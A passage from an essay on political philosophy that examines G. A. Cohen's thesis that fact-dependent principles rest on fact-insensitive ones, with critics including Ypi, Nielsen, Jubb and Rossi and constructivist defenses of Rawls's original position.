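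This seems a little too quick, because the new principle doesn't mention that we are human. It would therefore apply to intelligent creatures on another planet, and anyone who had thought that membership of our species was what mattered would learn something from it. Similarly, if only three of ten facts ever affected the verdicts in a table, we could replace its 1,024 rows with eight, and finding out which three would be a discovery. But Kofman is right that the principle about beings who can plan their lives doesn't explain why this capacity, rather than some other, calls for equal treatment. Cohen must either find a deeper principle that explains it or accept that the explanation stops there.

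Kofman also points out that real principles have many exceptions. A promise loses some or all of its force if someone obtained it by coercion or deception, and a duty to help can outweigh a trivial promise. A full statement of when to keep promises would contain a long list of conditions, and its fact-insensitive version would repeat the whole list after the word "if". Cohen can reply that many exceptions come from other principles. If you break a promise in order to save a life, you act on a principle about saving lives, and the principle about promises needn't include that exception.

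This keeps each principle short, but we still have to weigh the principles against each other when they conflict. Cohen believes there are several ultimate principles and that we have no "method for systematically combining them". Without a method, our verdicts in cases of conflict may again amount to a table. Johannsen, following the philosopher Pablo Gilabert, builds room for compromise into each fundamental principle, so that it requires people to do something only "to the extent that they reasonably can". This removes the contradiction between conflicting principles, but we still have to do all the weighing to decide what people can reasonably do.

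Cohen could accept having no formula for every conflict between principles of justice, because he can still ask what explains each principle. Mandle reports that Cohen wants political philosophers to work out what to believe about justice, even where the answer would not change how anyone acts. People who want their reflection to end in a decision also need some way to settle the conflicts.

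## Whether the chain must end in a principle free of facts

When someone supports a principle with a fact, Cohen asks why the fact counts, and he accepts only a deeper principle as the answer. Ypi thinks that anyone who demands this explanation for facts must also demand it for principles, and that nothing can then satisfy the demand.

### A regress of explanations

Ypi's model is the objection now known as the "Third Man", which Plato raised against his own theory of ideas in the *Parmenides*. Plato held that large things are all large because they share in a single idea, largeness. In the dialogue, Parmenides asks the young Socrates to consider the large things together with largeness itself. If largeness is itself large, a second largeness must explain what the whole group has in common, a third must explain what the second has in common with that group, and so on. The regress depends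 on three assumptions: something further explains why several things share a feature, nothing explains itself, and largeness is itself large.

Ypi finds counterparts of all three in Cohen. Cohen's speaker explains why we should keep promises by appealing to the principle that we should help people with their projects. Ypi then asks what explains why both principles apply. The answer requires a third principle, and the question comes up again.

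The comparison is weakest at the third assumption. Largeness joins the group that needs explaining because it is supposed to be large. But Cohen's first premise applies only where a fact supports a principle, so if no fact supports the principle that we should promote people's happiness, he has no further question to ask about it. Ypi thinks he can't stop there so easily. If the last principle is valid in itself, then it explains itself, which Cohen doesn't let facts do. Allowing this only for principles assumes the difference between principles and facts that he set out to prove.

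Johannsen agrees that Cohen would be hard pressed to defend such a restriction on its own, but he finds a basis for treating facts differently in Miller's point that a fact alone never entails a principle. He then separates three things that someone might want to know about the deeper principle:

- Why does the speaker accept it? She may cite another fact and another principle, but nothing in Cohen's premises prevents her from reaching a principle that she accepts without citing any fact.
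- Why does adding it explain anything? It makes the argument valid. If we asked for another premise to show that the argument is valid, we would end up like Lewis Carroll's Achilles, who can never finish. Some forms of inference have to be basic.
- Why does it count in favor of keeping promises? Cohen does owe an answer here, and the original fact provides it. Helping people with their projects is a reason to keep promises because their projects depend on promises.

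In the last answer, the principle and the fact each explain why the other counts. There is nothing wrong with this. The shape of a lock likewise explains why its key works, and the shape of the key explains why the lock opens.

Johannsen's answer stops the regress, but it conflicts with Cohen's claim that there is always an explanation of why a ground grounds what it grounds. On Johannsen's account, we eventually point to a valid argument, and no further premise explains why its premises support its conclusion. Cohen would do better to limit his claim to facts that support principles.

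The same problem arises in metaphysics. Suppose a ball is red because it is crimson. On a common view, something must explain why being crimson makes the ball red, something else must explain that explanation, and so on forever. In *Janus-Faced Grounding* (2023), Frugé reports that most of those who discuss this regress think it is harmless, but argues that it is vicious and that some facts about what grounds what therefore have no ground. If so, Cohen's general claim is false, although a claim limited to principles might still be true. In a doctoral dissertation, Oberle argues that if everything has a ground, then nothing is fundamental. If Cohen accepted that everything has a ground, he would have to give up his ultimate principles, unless something other than a fact or a deeper principle could ground them.

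Ypi also objects to Cohen's remark that few people believe in infinitely many principles. She argues that anyone who counts principles must take a view on whether they exist objectively, and Cohen had promised to stay neutral on that. Her objection is fair if he is counting true principles, but if he is counting the principles that a person holds, he can reply, as Johannsen does, that a finite mind has only a finite number of reasons for believing anything.

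### Principles in a web of belief

Nielsen (2012), in *Rescuing Political Theory from Fact-Insensitivity*, rejects the picture of a chain. He follows W. V. Quine in thinking of our beliefs as a web in which each belief depends on others for support. The principles we call fundamental are the most deeply embedded, and we would give them up last, but they still get some of their support from factual beliefs. Someone who kept asking for reasons might go in a large circle and never reach a principle that supports the others without needing support itself.

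Cohen anticipated this objection. He first replies that something has to settle how our beliefs bear on one another, and that if this were another belief in the web, it would start a regress. Nielsen answers, following Charles Peirce, that we can't revise all our beliefs at once but can revise any of them in time. His example is the law of excluded middle, the rule that any statement is either true or not true, which philosophers long thought could not be revised.

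Cohen's second reply is more effective. He says that even in a web of beliefs, some are practically independent of others. We don't check a theory of human psychology against the distances between galaxies, for example. Rawls's defenders believe that principles depend on particular facts about people, so they need a specific connection between the two, not just the general idea that all beliefs are connected. Cohen asks them for a case in which revising a principle gives someone reason to revise their beliefs about the facts that are supposed to support it. Nielsen replies that it is up to Cohen to show that his ultimate principles rely on no facts.

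Cohen's request seems to me a reasonable test of whether support runs in both directions, but a simple example shows more clearly that it can run only one way. Someone who stops believing that we should help people with their projects has learned nothing about whether projects depend on promises.

Nielsen is probably right that we could come to revise any of our principles, but a belief that we can revise may still concern something that doesn't depend on facts. A child who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 has a reason to change her mind after counting seven rows of eight chairs, but the chairs don't make 7 × 8 equal 56. Nielsen exempts mathematics and logic when he denies that there are fundamental principles in Cohen's sense, so he needs a reason other than revisability for treating morality differently.

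His discussion of respect comes closest to providing one. Cohen describes a chain that ends with the principle that we ought to respect any beings who have characteristics that merit respect, whether or not such beings exist. Nielsen suspects that this is a tautology. If it isn't, he argues, we need facts to know which characteristics merit respect and whether people like Hitler have them. He admits that his argument here is not conclusive.

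Facts about Hitler's character affect whether the principle requires us to respect him, but this shows only that we apply the principle to facts. Nielsen makes a similar mistake about Cohen's imaginary beings who live for twenty-four hours. He argues that if our ultimate principles were fact-insensitive, so short a life should make no difference to those principles. A short life need not change the principles, but it could greatly change what they require. The charge of tautology is more serious, because "respect whatever merits respect" explains nothing until Cohen names the characteristics that merit respect.

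### Valid arguments and good reasons

Jubb (2009), in *Logical and epistemic foundationalism about grounding*, accepts Cohen's thesis as a point of logic but accuses him of using "ground" in two senses. Premises ground a conclusion logically if it follows from them. They ground it epistemically if they also give us good reason to believe it, which requires good reason to believe the premises. Because a valid argument can have false premises, Jubb concludes that Cohen's thesis cannot refute any actual justification of a principle if its defenders can offer a plausible principle that fills the gap. He thinks Rawls and other contractualists can.

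Johannsen replies that a deeper principle may be necessary for justification without being sufficient. Someone might doubt that it is even necessary, because good arguments don't have to be deductively valid. Dark clouds are a good reason to expect rain, though they don't guarantee it. Perhaps facts can support principles in the same way, without a deeper principle.

Johannsen tests the idea by weakening his example about selfishness, so that a selfish character is only one of the things that can get in the way of promoting utility. This fact alone gives not even a weak reason to think that selfish people should try to change. It gives some reason only if we add the principle that people should promote utility. That reason is not decisive, since selfishness may be harmless in some settings and other obstacles may matter more.

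This is a good answer to the doubt about necessity, but it doesn't refute Jubb's main point. Jubb can agree that Rawls needs a deeper principle and say that Rawls has one. Cohen then has to object to the content of that principle, and the fact-insensitivity thesis won't help him do that.

Edward Hall raises a different objection on behalf of political realists, who think that political philosophers pay too little attention to how politics works. According to Rossi, Hall argues that even if facts make no difference to which principles are true, they limit which ones it makes sense to affirm. For example, a realist might reject a principle of equality, however attractive in theory, because we could put it into practice only with the help of a secret police.

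But the need for a secret police counts against the principle only because it is wrong to terrorize people. Andrew Forcehimes and Robert Talisse give Jubb and Hall a similar answer, arguing that critics defeat themselves if they rely on fact-insensitive principles to attack Cohen's thesis. Rossi disagrees. He thinks a critic can consistently accept that the thesis is true, and even that its truth depends on no facts, while arguing that it is trivial, as Jubb does, or that it hinders productive political philosophy, as Hall does. Forcehimes and Talisse's reply is strong against critics who deny the thesis, but weaker against those who only deny that it matters.

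### Facts that a principle takes for granted

David Miller suggests that even an ultimate principle depends on at least one fact, namely that people can do what it requires or have what it protects. The principle "respect people's will", for example, presupposes that people are capable of self-conscious willing. Cohen replies that this capacity is no more a reason to respect people's will than to frustrate it, since a principle of frustrating people's will presupposes it too. Rossi compares this to an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. An order to clench your teeth presupposes that you have teeth, but that is not part of the reason for the order.

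Rossi doesn't think this settles the matter, because a fact may be part of the ground for several incompatible principles even if another consideration is needed to decide between them. Cohen's own example supports Rossi's point. The fact that people's projects depend on promises supports keeping promises if we should help people with their projects, but it would support breaking promises if we should hinder those projects. If a fact that could support opposite principles were never part of a ground, facts would hardly ever support anything.

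Cohen can give a better reply by restating the principle as a requirement to respect the will of any beings who have one. This principle would still hold in a universe of stones, where it would require nothing of anybody. The fact that people have wills would then give the principle something to apply to, but would not help to make it correct.

### From ultimate principles to political judgments

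Rossi's main objection, which does not dispute the premises, is that fact-insensitive principles cannot adequately determine our judgments about politics. He accepts that some of these principles are true and non-trivial. Cohen believes that justice may be unachievable and still be a "governing" ideal. To be governed by it, we have to get from ultimate principles to rules of regulation, which are the rules that a society adopts for their expected effects. Rossi thinks Cohen has no method for doing this.

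Rossi takes an example from Cohen. Britain's council tax groups homes into bands by value, so the tax goes up in steps. Cohen thinks this is clearly inconsistent with the principle that the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens. But he answers objections to this judgment with further intuitions about hypothetical cases. Rossi asks why we should formulate the principle at all if intuition has to decide both whether it is right and whether the tax conforms to it.

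Knowing what a perfectly just society would be like may not help either, a point Rossi borrows from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose perfect justice requires both full equality and full liberty, and we have to choose between a society that falls short on equality and one that falls short on liberty. We can't tell from a description of the ideal which shortfall is worse. Cohen accepts that values conflict like this and writes that "discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate". Rossi concludes that a political theory can be free of facts or guide judgment about particular cases, but not both.

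I don't think that follows. "Maximize total happiness" depends on no facts, and anyone who knew all the effects of two policies could use it to rank them. Rossi himself points out that consequentialist theories can give detailed and demanding prescriptions. He argues that fact-free principles have to come from intuition, but a single principle from intuition could still rank every option. Cohen lacks a ranking because he has no method for combining principles, and someone with several fact-sensitive principles and no such method would have the same trouble.

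Johannsen describes a case in which a person's choice of deep principle matters a good deal. Egalitarians have generally assumed that governments can't influence how natural abilities are distributed, so they try to correct for unequal abilities by redistributing money and other social goods. Cohen thinks that unequal ability is unfair in itself. Ronald Dworkin and Kok-Chor Tan think it is unfair only if it affects people's access to social goods. As long as nobody can change people's abilities, the disagreement makes little difference to policy. If genetic technology could raise people's abilities, Cohen's view might support giving priority to the least able, while Dworkin's and Tan's might give no reason to do so.

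Egalitarians would need a deep principle to see that the new genetic technology raised a question of justice at all, and they could not get that principle from their existing rules about money. The principle would not determine how much of their budget to spend on genetic treatment instead of schools.

### Whether principles explain anything

Cohen's second premise requires principles to explain why facts count. A debate in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral claims, has put this in doubt. Part of the debate's background is the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth's argument that commands cannot create all our obligations, because they oblige us only if we already ought to obey whoever gives them. Estlund compares Cohen's argument to a similar one about God's commands.

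Mark Schroeder has argued that Cudworth's objection proves too much, as Fogal and Risberg report in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*. It threatens to rule out any perfectly general explanatory theory of morality, because if every explanation of an obligation appeals to a prior obligation, no theory can explain all obligations. Cohen could accept this result, since he doesn't claim that ultimate principles have an explanation. But someone who wants a complete theory has a motive to reject his second premise.

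In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, Berker argues directly that principles don't explain facts in this way. In this debate, "facts" include moral truths, such as the truth that a certain act was wrong. Suppose Ann breaks a promise, and her act is wrong unless something outweighs the promise. If Berker is right, a principle about promises doesn't help in this way to explain why her act is wrong.

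If the principle is that breaking a promise fully makes an act wrong, then Ann's breaking her promise is enough to explain why she acted wrongly, and the principle is redundant. The principle might instead be only that, necessarily, any act that breaks a promise is wrong. But that is a correlation, and even a necessary one may explain nothing. For example, any ball that is red and round must be red, but nobody would cite this to explain why a particular ball is red.

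Berker then considers a position much closer to Cohen's, on which the principle explains why breaking the promise makes Ann's act wrong but doesn't itself help to make it wrong. He objects that general truths don't usually explain their instances, and that the instances more plausibly explain the general truths. On Berker's view, a principle may merely summarize many particular explanations, such as that this act was wrong because it broke a promise and that another was wrong for the same reason.

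Berker also examines several ways of giving principles a larger role. One is to write the principle into its own content, so that breaking a promise and this very principle together make an act wrong. Berker finds this circular, because the principle would then have to help explain its own power to explain. Another idea, drawn from Kit Fine's work, is that "because" has a normative sense and a metaphysical sense. The principle could use "because" in the normative sense while helping to explain wrongness in the metaphysical sense. Berker replies that if the two senses are unrelated, it is a mystery why a truth about one should help explain anything in the other. Defining the normative sense through the metaphysical one in the most natural way leads to the same circularity.

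Fogal and Risberg defend the explanatory role of principles. They start from the widely accepted claim that if one person is good, anyone exactly like that person in every natural respect must be good too. They argue that this pattern needs an explanation and that Berker's view does not provide one. If general principles help to make people good and acts wrong, we should expect like cases to match. But if principles only summarize particular explanations, we still need to know why those explanations never differ between two cases that are otherwise the same. This is a real difficulty for Berker, though it doesn't show what is wrong with his argument that principles are redundant.

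Pekka Väyrynen describes a strong intuition that normative facts depend on other facts and are explained by them. Fogal and Risberg accept this for particular moral facts, such as the wrongness of what Ann did, but find it far less clear for fundamental principles. Cohen also needs to exclude ultimate principles from this claim, since they would not be fact-insensitive if they held because of natural facts.

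If Fogal and Risberg are right, this debate doesn't threaten Cohen's second premise. If Berker is right, whether the premise is threatened depends on how far his argument extends. Berker discusses individual acts and takes no position on what explains principles themselves, so Cohen could say that a deep principle explains a shallower one even if neither helps explain why Ann acted wrongly. But keeping a promise is often a way of helping someone with a project, so the principle about promises looks rather like an instance of the principle about projects. If general truths don't explain their instances, the deeper principle may not explain the shallower one either.

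A person who accepted Berker's view would still have fact-insensitive principles. She could believe that we should help people with their projects, and keep believing it if she learned that promises were useless. But she would give up Cohen's claim that such principles are "the ultimate foundation of all principles". They would instead be general statements of what she thinks about cases.

### Agony as a counterexample

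Near the end of his paper, Berker considers the view that nothing explains why the way agony feels is a reason to avoid future agony. He thinks this view need not be mysterious, and he offers it as an option for philosophers who believe that some normative facts have no ground. He doesn't direct it at Cohen, but it is a good test of Cohen's premises.

Suppose someone holds that people should keep their hands off hot stoves. Asked why, she says that touching one causes agony. Asked why that matters, she says it is because of what agony is like. Asked why this is a reason to avoid agony, she says that it just is, and that anyone who has been badly burned will understand.

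Cohen would say that she is relying on the principle that people should avoid agony. She would agree that she accepts this principle and would still accept it if stoves were harmless. It is harder to test whether the principle depends on what agony is like, because a pleasant feeling would not be agony. We can instead ask whether people should avoid anything that feels as bad as a severe burn actually feels. She could say yes even about a world where nothing ever felt that way. So she has a principle that depends on no facts, as Cohen predicted.

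But she need not agree that the principle explains why agony counts. She could say that each episode of agony gives the person who faces it a reason to avoid it, simply because of how it feels, and that the principle is a generalization about these reasons. Cohen's test of denying the fact can't decide between the two views, because both have the same implications for what people should do in every possible world and differ only in how they explain it.

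The example is aimed at Cohen's first premise. The speaker denies that there is anything to explain, so she doesn't take up his challenge to find an explanation that uses no deeper principle. The premise is much less obvious than Cohen thinks if Frugé is right that some facts about grounding have no ground.

The example would help Rawls little even if it succeeded. Agony plausibly counts without further explanation, because it is hard to think of anything more basic that would explain why it does. It is much less plausible that talented people's refusal to do certain jobs without high pay counts in favor of unequal incomes without further explanation. Rawls does explain why it counts, by saying that the higher pay benefits the worst-off, but that explanation depends on a further principle about whose benefit matters.

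## Constructivist replies: ending the chain in a procedure or a conception of persons

Rawls thinks higher pay for talented people can be just if it benefits the worst-off, because the parties in the original position would choose the difference principle. Cohen can then ask why it matters what these imaginary people would choose. Constructivists have answered with a principle that endorses the original position, with a rule about how to theorize, and with a moral view of what people are.

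### A principle that endorses the original position

Estlund imagines a Rawlsian who accepts Cohen's demand and looks for the deeper principle. This Rawlsian says that, whatever the facts may be, institutions ought to meet the principles that the parties in the original position would choose given those facts. Estlund calls this the unearthed Rawlsian principle.

The unearthed principle does not depend on any of the facts that the parties use. For example, if human psychology made a society governed by the difference principle unstable, the parties might choose a guaranteed minimum income instead, and the same principle would then require institutions to provide it.

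So Rawls could accept Cohen's conclusion without changing anything he says about liberty or incomes. His two principles would keep their content, as Cohen acknowledges, and the same facts would still support them. Estlund describes what remains of the objection as a formal complaint that Rawls was wrong to call his two principles fundamental, because a deeper principle explains them.

Rawls probably never denied this. Cohen relies on Rawls's remark that we must justify conceptions of justice by "the conditions of our life as we know it or not at all". Mandle (2003), in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, thinks that Rawls was excluding two other kinds of principle: those that a society could follow only if its citizens were deceived about their basis, as with Plato's noble lie, and those that depend on an afterlife to correct the injustices of this life. Mandle takes Rawls's phrase "first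 principles of justice" to mean only that these principles do not derive from other principles of justice. They could still derive from moral principles of another kind.

Some of Rawls's other remarks are harder to reconcile with Cohen's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes him as writing that constructivist first principles depend partly on general beliefs about human nature, and are not "true in all possible worlds". But it also offers a reading that reconciles these remarks with the thesis. On this reading, a first principle picks out the features that make institutions just or unjust, so that people can act for the reasons it gives. For example, a citizen can support a tax because it helps the worst-off, as the difference principle recommends. The unearthed principle doesn't mention any feature of a tax that makes it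 just, and people can't use it until they work out what the parties would choose. Rawls could therefore hold that all first principles depend on facts and accept that a principle about first principles does not. Kurtulmus (2009), in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, likewise denies both that Rawls rejects Cohen's thesis and that the thesis would undermine the original position.

This defends Rawls's consistency but doesn't explain why the original position has any authority. Estlund compares the problem to the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. God's forbidding murder can make it wrong only if it is already wrong to disobey God, and God cannot make that true by another command. Estlund says the same of any view that derives moral principles from the decisions of some agency or procedure. If the parties in the original position announced that real societies ought to follow their choices,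 the announcement would have authority only if their choices already had it.

There are unearthed principles for rival procedures too. Harsanyi's choosers favor the highest average well-being over the difference principle, but "institutions ought to meet whatever principles Harsanyi's choosers would select" is as independent of the facts as the Rawlsian version. So we can't use Cohen's test to decide which of these two principles to accept. Estlund allows that the unearthed principle may itself need deeper principles to justify using the "original position machine".

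### Ending the chain in a rule for theorists

Ronzoni and Valentini think the chain can end in a principle that is not about how to act. Cohen had already considered this reply. He calls a principle "methodological" if it is a rule for arriving at principles of action, without directly prescribing any action.

Ronzoni and Valentini agree that "Adopt whatever the original position selects" can't be the last principle in the chain, because anyone can ask why we should use that procedure and not another. They look instead for a standard of good theorizing, and arrive at the following sequence.

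| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | People ought to act on the principles that constructive procedure X delivers | Rule of action |
| F1 | X is the most appropriate way to justify principles without appealing to independent moral facts | Fact |
| P2 | Nobody ought to put forward principles whose validity depends on independent moral facts | Rule for theorists |
| F2 | There is no compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, and none that they don't | Fact |
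| P3 | Theorists ought not to start from assumptions whose truth is beyond what they can plausibly claim to know | Rule for theorists |

As in Cohen's example about promises, the support runs from the bottom of the table to the top. The lack of proof in F2 matters because of P3, and together they support P2. P2 explains why it matters that X avoids appealing to moral facts, and P2 and F1 together are supposed to support P1.

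The sequence has the form Cohen requires, since P3 rests on no facts. But P3 applies to economics as much as to ethics, and it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to keep a promise. Ronzoni and Valentini compare it to the principle that a theory should not contradict itself. When constructivists hold that all sound principles depend on facts, they mean principles that guide action, such as Rawls's two principles of justice, not requirements like P3.

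Cohen answers this kind of reply by saying that "procedure is not ultimate". Rawls admits that not everything in his theory comes out of the procedure, so we must also consider the principles that justify using it. Rawls makes the parties equals and puts them behind the veil of ignorance because he thinks we should regard people as free and equal. Cohen considers this a substantive principle about people, and if he is right, P3 is not enough to justify the original position.

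Ronzoni and Valentini reply that freedom and equality are demands of justification among people who disagree. They imagine three people with their own plans of life who need common rules to avoid getting in each other's way. A thinks society should be a hierarchy, B thinks people with ginger hair should get a larger share of goods, and C thinks all human beings are equal. Each can see that none of them can prove their view.

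If A imposed a hierarchy on B and C, A would be acting on a principle that A cannot claim to know is valid. Ronzoni and Valentini regard this as irrational, and their argument does not depend on B and C deserving better treatment. A, B and C must therefore set their convictions aside and reason only from what none of them disputes, namely that each wants to pursue a plan of life and all want to coordinate. Suppose A proposes letting Rex, who may be A or anybody else, decide everything. B and C have no reason to think that Rex knows better than they do, so they have no reason to agree. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that where nobody has special authority, a rule is justified only if everyone it governs could accept it.

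This equality is a constraint on how the three of them may choose their rules. It is distinct from C's own belief in equality, which C has to set aside along with the others' beliefs about hierarchy and ginger hair.

Many procedures would meet the constraint. Besides the original position, Ronzoni and Valentini mention Kant's categorical imperative and T. M. Scanlon's test, on which an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. P3 doesn't select one of these, and they may answer some questions differently. Ronzoni and Valentini accept this but expect every plausible procedure to exclude certain rules, such as one permitting torture for fun or one prohibiting gay marriage. They also consider the objection that people who disagree could simply toss a coin or take a vote. Either method would avoid any appeal to moral truths, but they reply that people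 would first have to accept it as a fair way to settle the matter.

### From modesty to equality

Ronzoni and Valentini say they have only sketched how P1 might follow from methodological principles, and the sketch has a gap. P2 forbids theorists to make certain claims, but a theorist could comply by making no claims about morality at all. According to F1, X is the best way to justify principles without making the forbidden claims, so anyone who wants to justify principles should use X. It doesn't follow that people ought to act on the results. That conclusion needs a further principle about how to act, perhaps that people ought to live by the rules with the best available justification.

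The step from ignorance to equality has a similar gap. Suppose that A says, "I don't claim that hierarchy is just. I happen to want it, and I'm strong enough to get it." Ronzoni and Valentini argue that only someone sure that there are no moral truths could conclude that might makes right, and nobody is entitled to be sure of that. This is a good answer to a person who claims a right to rule, but A claims no such right and has no theory that could rest on an unsound assumption. To object to A's conduct, B and C need the principle that nobody may impose rules on others without being able to justify the rules to them. They can't prove that principle, and if it is a moral claim, under P3 they may not start from it. Estlund suggests that Cohen would ask them what gives this method of justification its moral significance, if not a deeper principle.

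Ronzoni and Valentini also argue that everyone must take part in the justification because anyone could turn out to be right. But even if anyone could be right, some people may be more likely to be right than others. When doctors disagree about a diagnosis and none of them can prove their view, we give more weight to the doctor with the better record. Perhaps nobody has a better record in moral matters, but that is a claim about morality that itself needs defense. The chance of being right also seems a poor reason for including people. Babies have no opinions about social rules, yet rules that took no account of babies would be unjust.

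The requirement of unanimous agreement depends on further assumptions. Victims would refuse to accept a rule permitting torture for fun, but a torturer who had a say would refuse to accept a ban. Likewise, opponents of gay marriage would reject a rule that allowed it. To favor one side, the procedure must either specify what happens when people fail to agree or exclude some objections as unreasonable. Ronzoni and Valentini ask what people would agree to under a "plausible conception of human rationality", and perhaps the torturer's refusal would not count under such a conception. But a cruel person need not be confused or mistaken about anything. It is hard to see how a rule about what theorists may assume could disqualify the torturer's objection but not the victim's.

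Others have found the same weakness in related arguments. Rainer Forst bases justice on each person's right to justification. Besch, in *On the Right to Justification and Discursive Respect*, objects that people can reasonably disagree about whether everyone is owed an equal say, so the right can support principles of justice only for those who already grant it. De Maagt (2017), in *Constructing Morality*, states a general dilemma for Kantian constructivists, who try to derive morality from commitments that a person has simply by being an agent. A starting point that nobody can escape may lead to no interesting moral conclusions, while one that does lead to them may turn out to be optional. De Maagt thinks that some arguments can avoid the dilemma, and finds those that follow the philosopher Alan Gewirth the most promising.

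The argument from P3 faces this dilemma. Anyone who theorizes should probably accept P3, but equality does not follow from it alone. If we add that people are owed a justification for the rules that others impose on them, we get some way towards equality, but A could reject this addition without making a mistake in reasoning. The added principle is a modest moral one, though, since it doesn't mention income, talent or luck, and people who disagree about all of those could accept it. A constructivist who adopted it would have a fact-insensitive principle of action at the base of the theory, as Cohen predicted, and would still need the procedure to work out what a just economy is like.

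### A moral conception of the person

Some constructivists willingly start with a moral premise. De Maagt (2014), in *In defence of fact-dependency*, agrees with Cohen that the foundation of morality cannot be empirical, and argues that constructivists have a suitable foundation in a moral conception of the person, which depends on no facts and is not a principle of justice. The fundamental principles of justice can then depend partly on facts.

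Dumitru (2020), in *How should we justify moral principles?*, describes this foundation as a "supreme principle of morality", which requires respect for persons as free and equal. De Maagt follows Kant, who thought that the categorical imperative rests on reason alone but used facts about human vulnerability and dependence to work out what morality requires. For instance, creatures who never needed anyone's help might owe one another respect without a duty of mutual aid.

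Rawls describes his own theory in similar terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that only the substantive principles of political right and justice are constructed, while the procedure is "simply laid out" from ideas that include conceptions of society and the person. He thinks of citizens as having two moral powers: a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. These powers help explain features of the original position that might otherwise look arbitrary. For example, the parties want liberties and income because the citizens they represent need them to pursue and revise their plans.

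A conception of the person cannot end the chain of justification alone. "People are free and equal" is not a directive, so on Cohen's definitions it is a fact if it is true, just as "pain is bad" is. Cohen can then ask why this fact supports the original position. The natural answer is that we ought to choose the rules of our society in a way that treats people as free and equal, which is a principle. Dumitru's wording already includes a principle, the requirement to respect persons. De Maagt can accept this and still maintain that the principle belongs to morality in general and not to justice in particular, which is consistent with Cohen's thesis.

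How much the conception of persons contains matters more than what it is called. Dumitru quotes Cohen's suspicion that fact-free principles lie "hidden within the unstated content" of the idea that people are free and equal. If "equal" means only that everyone's interests deserve the same consideration, Rawls and Harsanyi could both agree, and they would still need other reasons to choose between an economy with the highest minimum and one with the highest average. But if "equal" means that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, the conception already contains most of a theory of distributive justice, and one much closer to Cohen's than to Rawls's. Bertram expects our fact-independent principles to be fairly substantive, and suggests, for example, the principle that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect.

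*Justice and the Crooked Wood of Human Nature* (2014) defends Rawls more boldly, arguing that he uses no facts to define his procedure or to argue for its result. He defines citizens and societies in moral terms, and we need facts only to determine whether actual people fit the definitions and whether the principles could be stable. On this view, Rawls resembles a geometer who proves something about triangles and leaves a surveyor to find out whether a particular field is triangular. This would greatly reduce his disagreement with Cohen, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that first principles depend partly on the general beliefs about human nature that the parties may use.

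Cohen can still ask why we should regard people as free and equal. In his later work, Rawls leaves this question to what he calls comprehensive doctrines, such as religions and general moral philosophies. Mandle compares the original position to a module that fits into many such doctrines. A Christian might think people are equal because God made them so, while a Kantian might appeal to their capacity to reason, and both could use the same procedure. Rawls thought that in a religiously divided society, insisting on agreement about foundations could make it harder to agree on institutions.

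A commenter on Mandle's post objected that this strategy belongs to *Political Liberalism* (1993), not *A Theory of Justice*. Another replied that the justification for the original position had changed between the two books, but the facts and intuitions that go into it had not. Cohen's criticism of those facts would therefore apply to both.

### Why a procedure cannot justify its own design

The design of the original position excludes some theories of justice from the start. Robert Nozick, who thought that any distribution is just if it results from free exchange between people entitled to what they own, objected that the original position cannot take this possibility into account. Cohen adds that it excludes concern for how much one person gets compared with another, because each party cares only about how their own client will do.

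Estlund defends Rawls against the charge that this begs the question. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one of its premises, so it is no special fault in Rawls's argument that Nozick and Cohen can't accept all of his premises. They also can't reject his premises simply because they dislike the principles that follow. They need an objection to the set-up that doesn't assume their own theories of justice. For the same reason, Rawls can't defend the set-up merely by pointing out that its parties choose his two principles.

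The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a form of moral constructivism which holds that the principles we ought to accept are those that agents would endorse under idealized rational deliberation. For any idealized reflection, somebody has to decide who takes part, what they learn, how they combine their views and when they stop. One reason to leave these decisions to the reflection itself is that its participants will know more than its designer and have longer to think.

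But a procedure can approve of itself without being a good one. Suppose seven people reflect together, and after discussion four think the group should decide by majority vote while three think it should act only when everyone agrees. If the group began with majority rule, the proposal to require unanimity gets only three votes and fails. If it began with unanimity, the proposal to switch to majority rule gets four of the seven votes it needs and also fails. The same people with the same opinions would keep whichever rule their designer gave them. A procedure of asking Rex may also approve of itself, since Rex may well say that the others should keep asking him.

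In the earlier formula for reflection, P = f(F, A), the principles P might include "use f". This supports the procedure f only for someone who already has a reason to trust its results. A result against using f is more informative. If the seven people had voted by five to two to abandon majority rule, anyone who trusted majority rule would have had a reason to give it up. So a designer could reasonably reject a procedure whose results include a principle against using it, but would still have to choose among the many procedures without that problem.

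Someone might reply that a wide enough circle of justification is harmless. When Rawls tests the original position against our considered convictions, he defends it from outside the procedure, since the convictions are ours, not the parties'. But the search for reflective equilibrium also has a design, because somebody must decide whose convictions count and which are reliable enough to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear whether Rawls would have counted this search as a constructive procedure. If he had, its design would need a defense too. At some point, people have to rely on judgments that no procedure has given them.

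Bertram suggests a more modest role for the original position. A Rawlsian could concede that the procedure doesn't make our deepest commitments valid, and claim only that it is the best method for finding out what they are. The method would still need independent support, just as we test a thermometer's accuracy in melting ice rather than by reading it twice.

Each input also needs an outside defense. Suppose a designer doesn't allow the reflection to change talented people's present demands for high pay, and the reflection then approves of high pay. The designer can't cite this approval as a reason for having fixed those demands, because the same people might have rejected high pay if they had been free to reconsider their demands.

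## Facts about human motives and about cost

A hypothetical society has two equally large groups, the talented and everyone else. Under equal pay, each person gets 100. If the talented are paid more than the others, they produce more, and they get 160 while the others get 110. If the talented produced as much for equal pay, everyone would get 135.

| Scheme | The talented | The others | Average |
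|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, lower output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Higher pay for the talented, higher output | 160 | 110 | 135 |
| Equal pay, higher output | 135 | 135 | 135 |

The difference principle favors the last scheme because it gives the worst-off group the most. The principle selects 160 and 110 only if that scheme is unavailable, and the only obstacle to it is that the talented won't work so hard for equal pay. Rawls's parties would know this as a general fact about how people respond to pay, but it is the talented who make it true by what they are willing to do.

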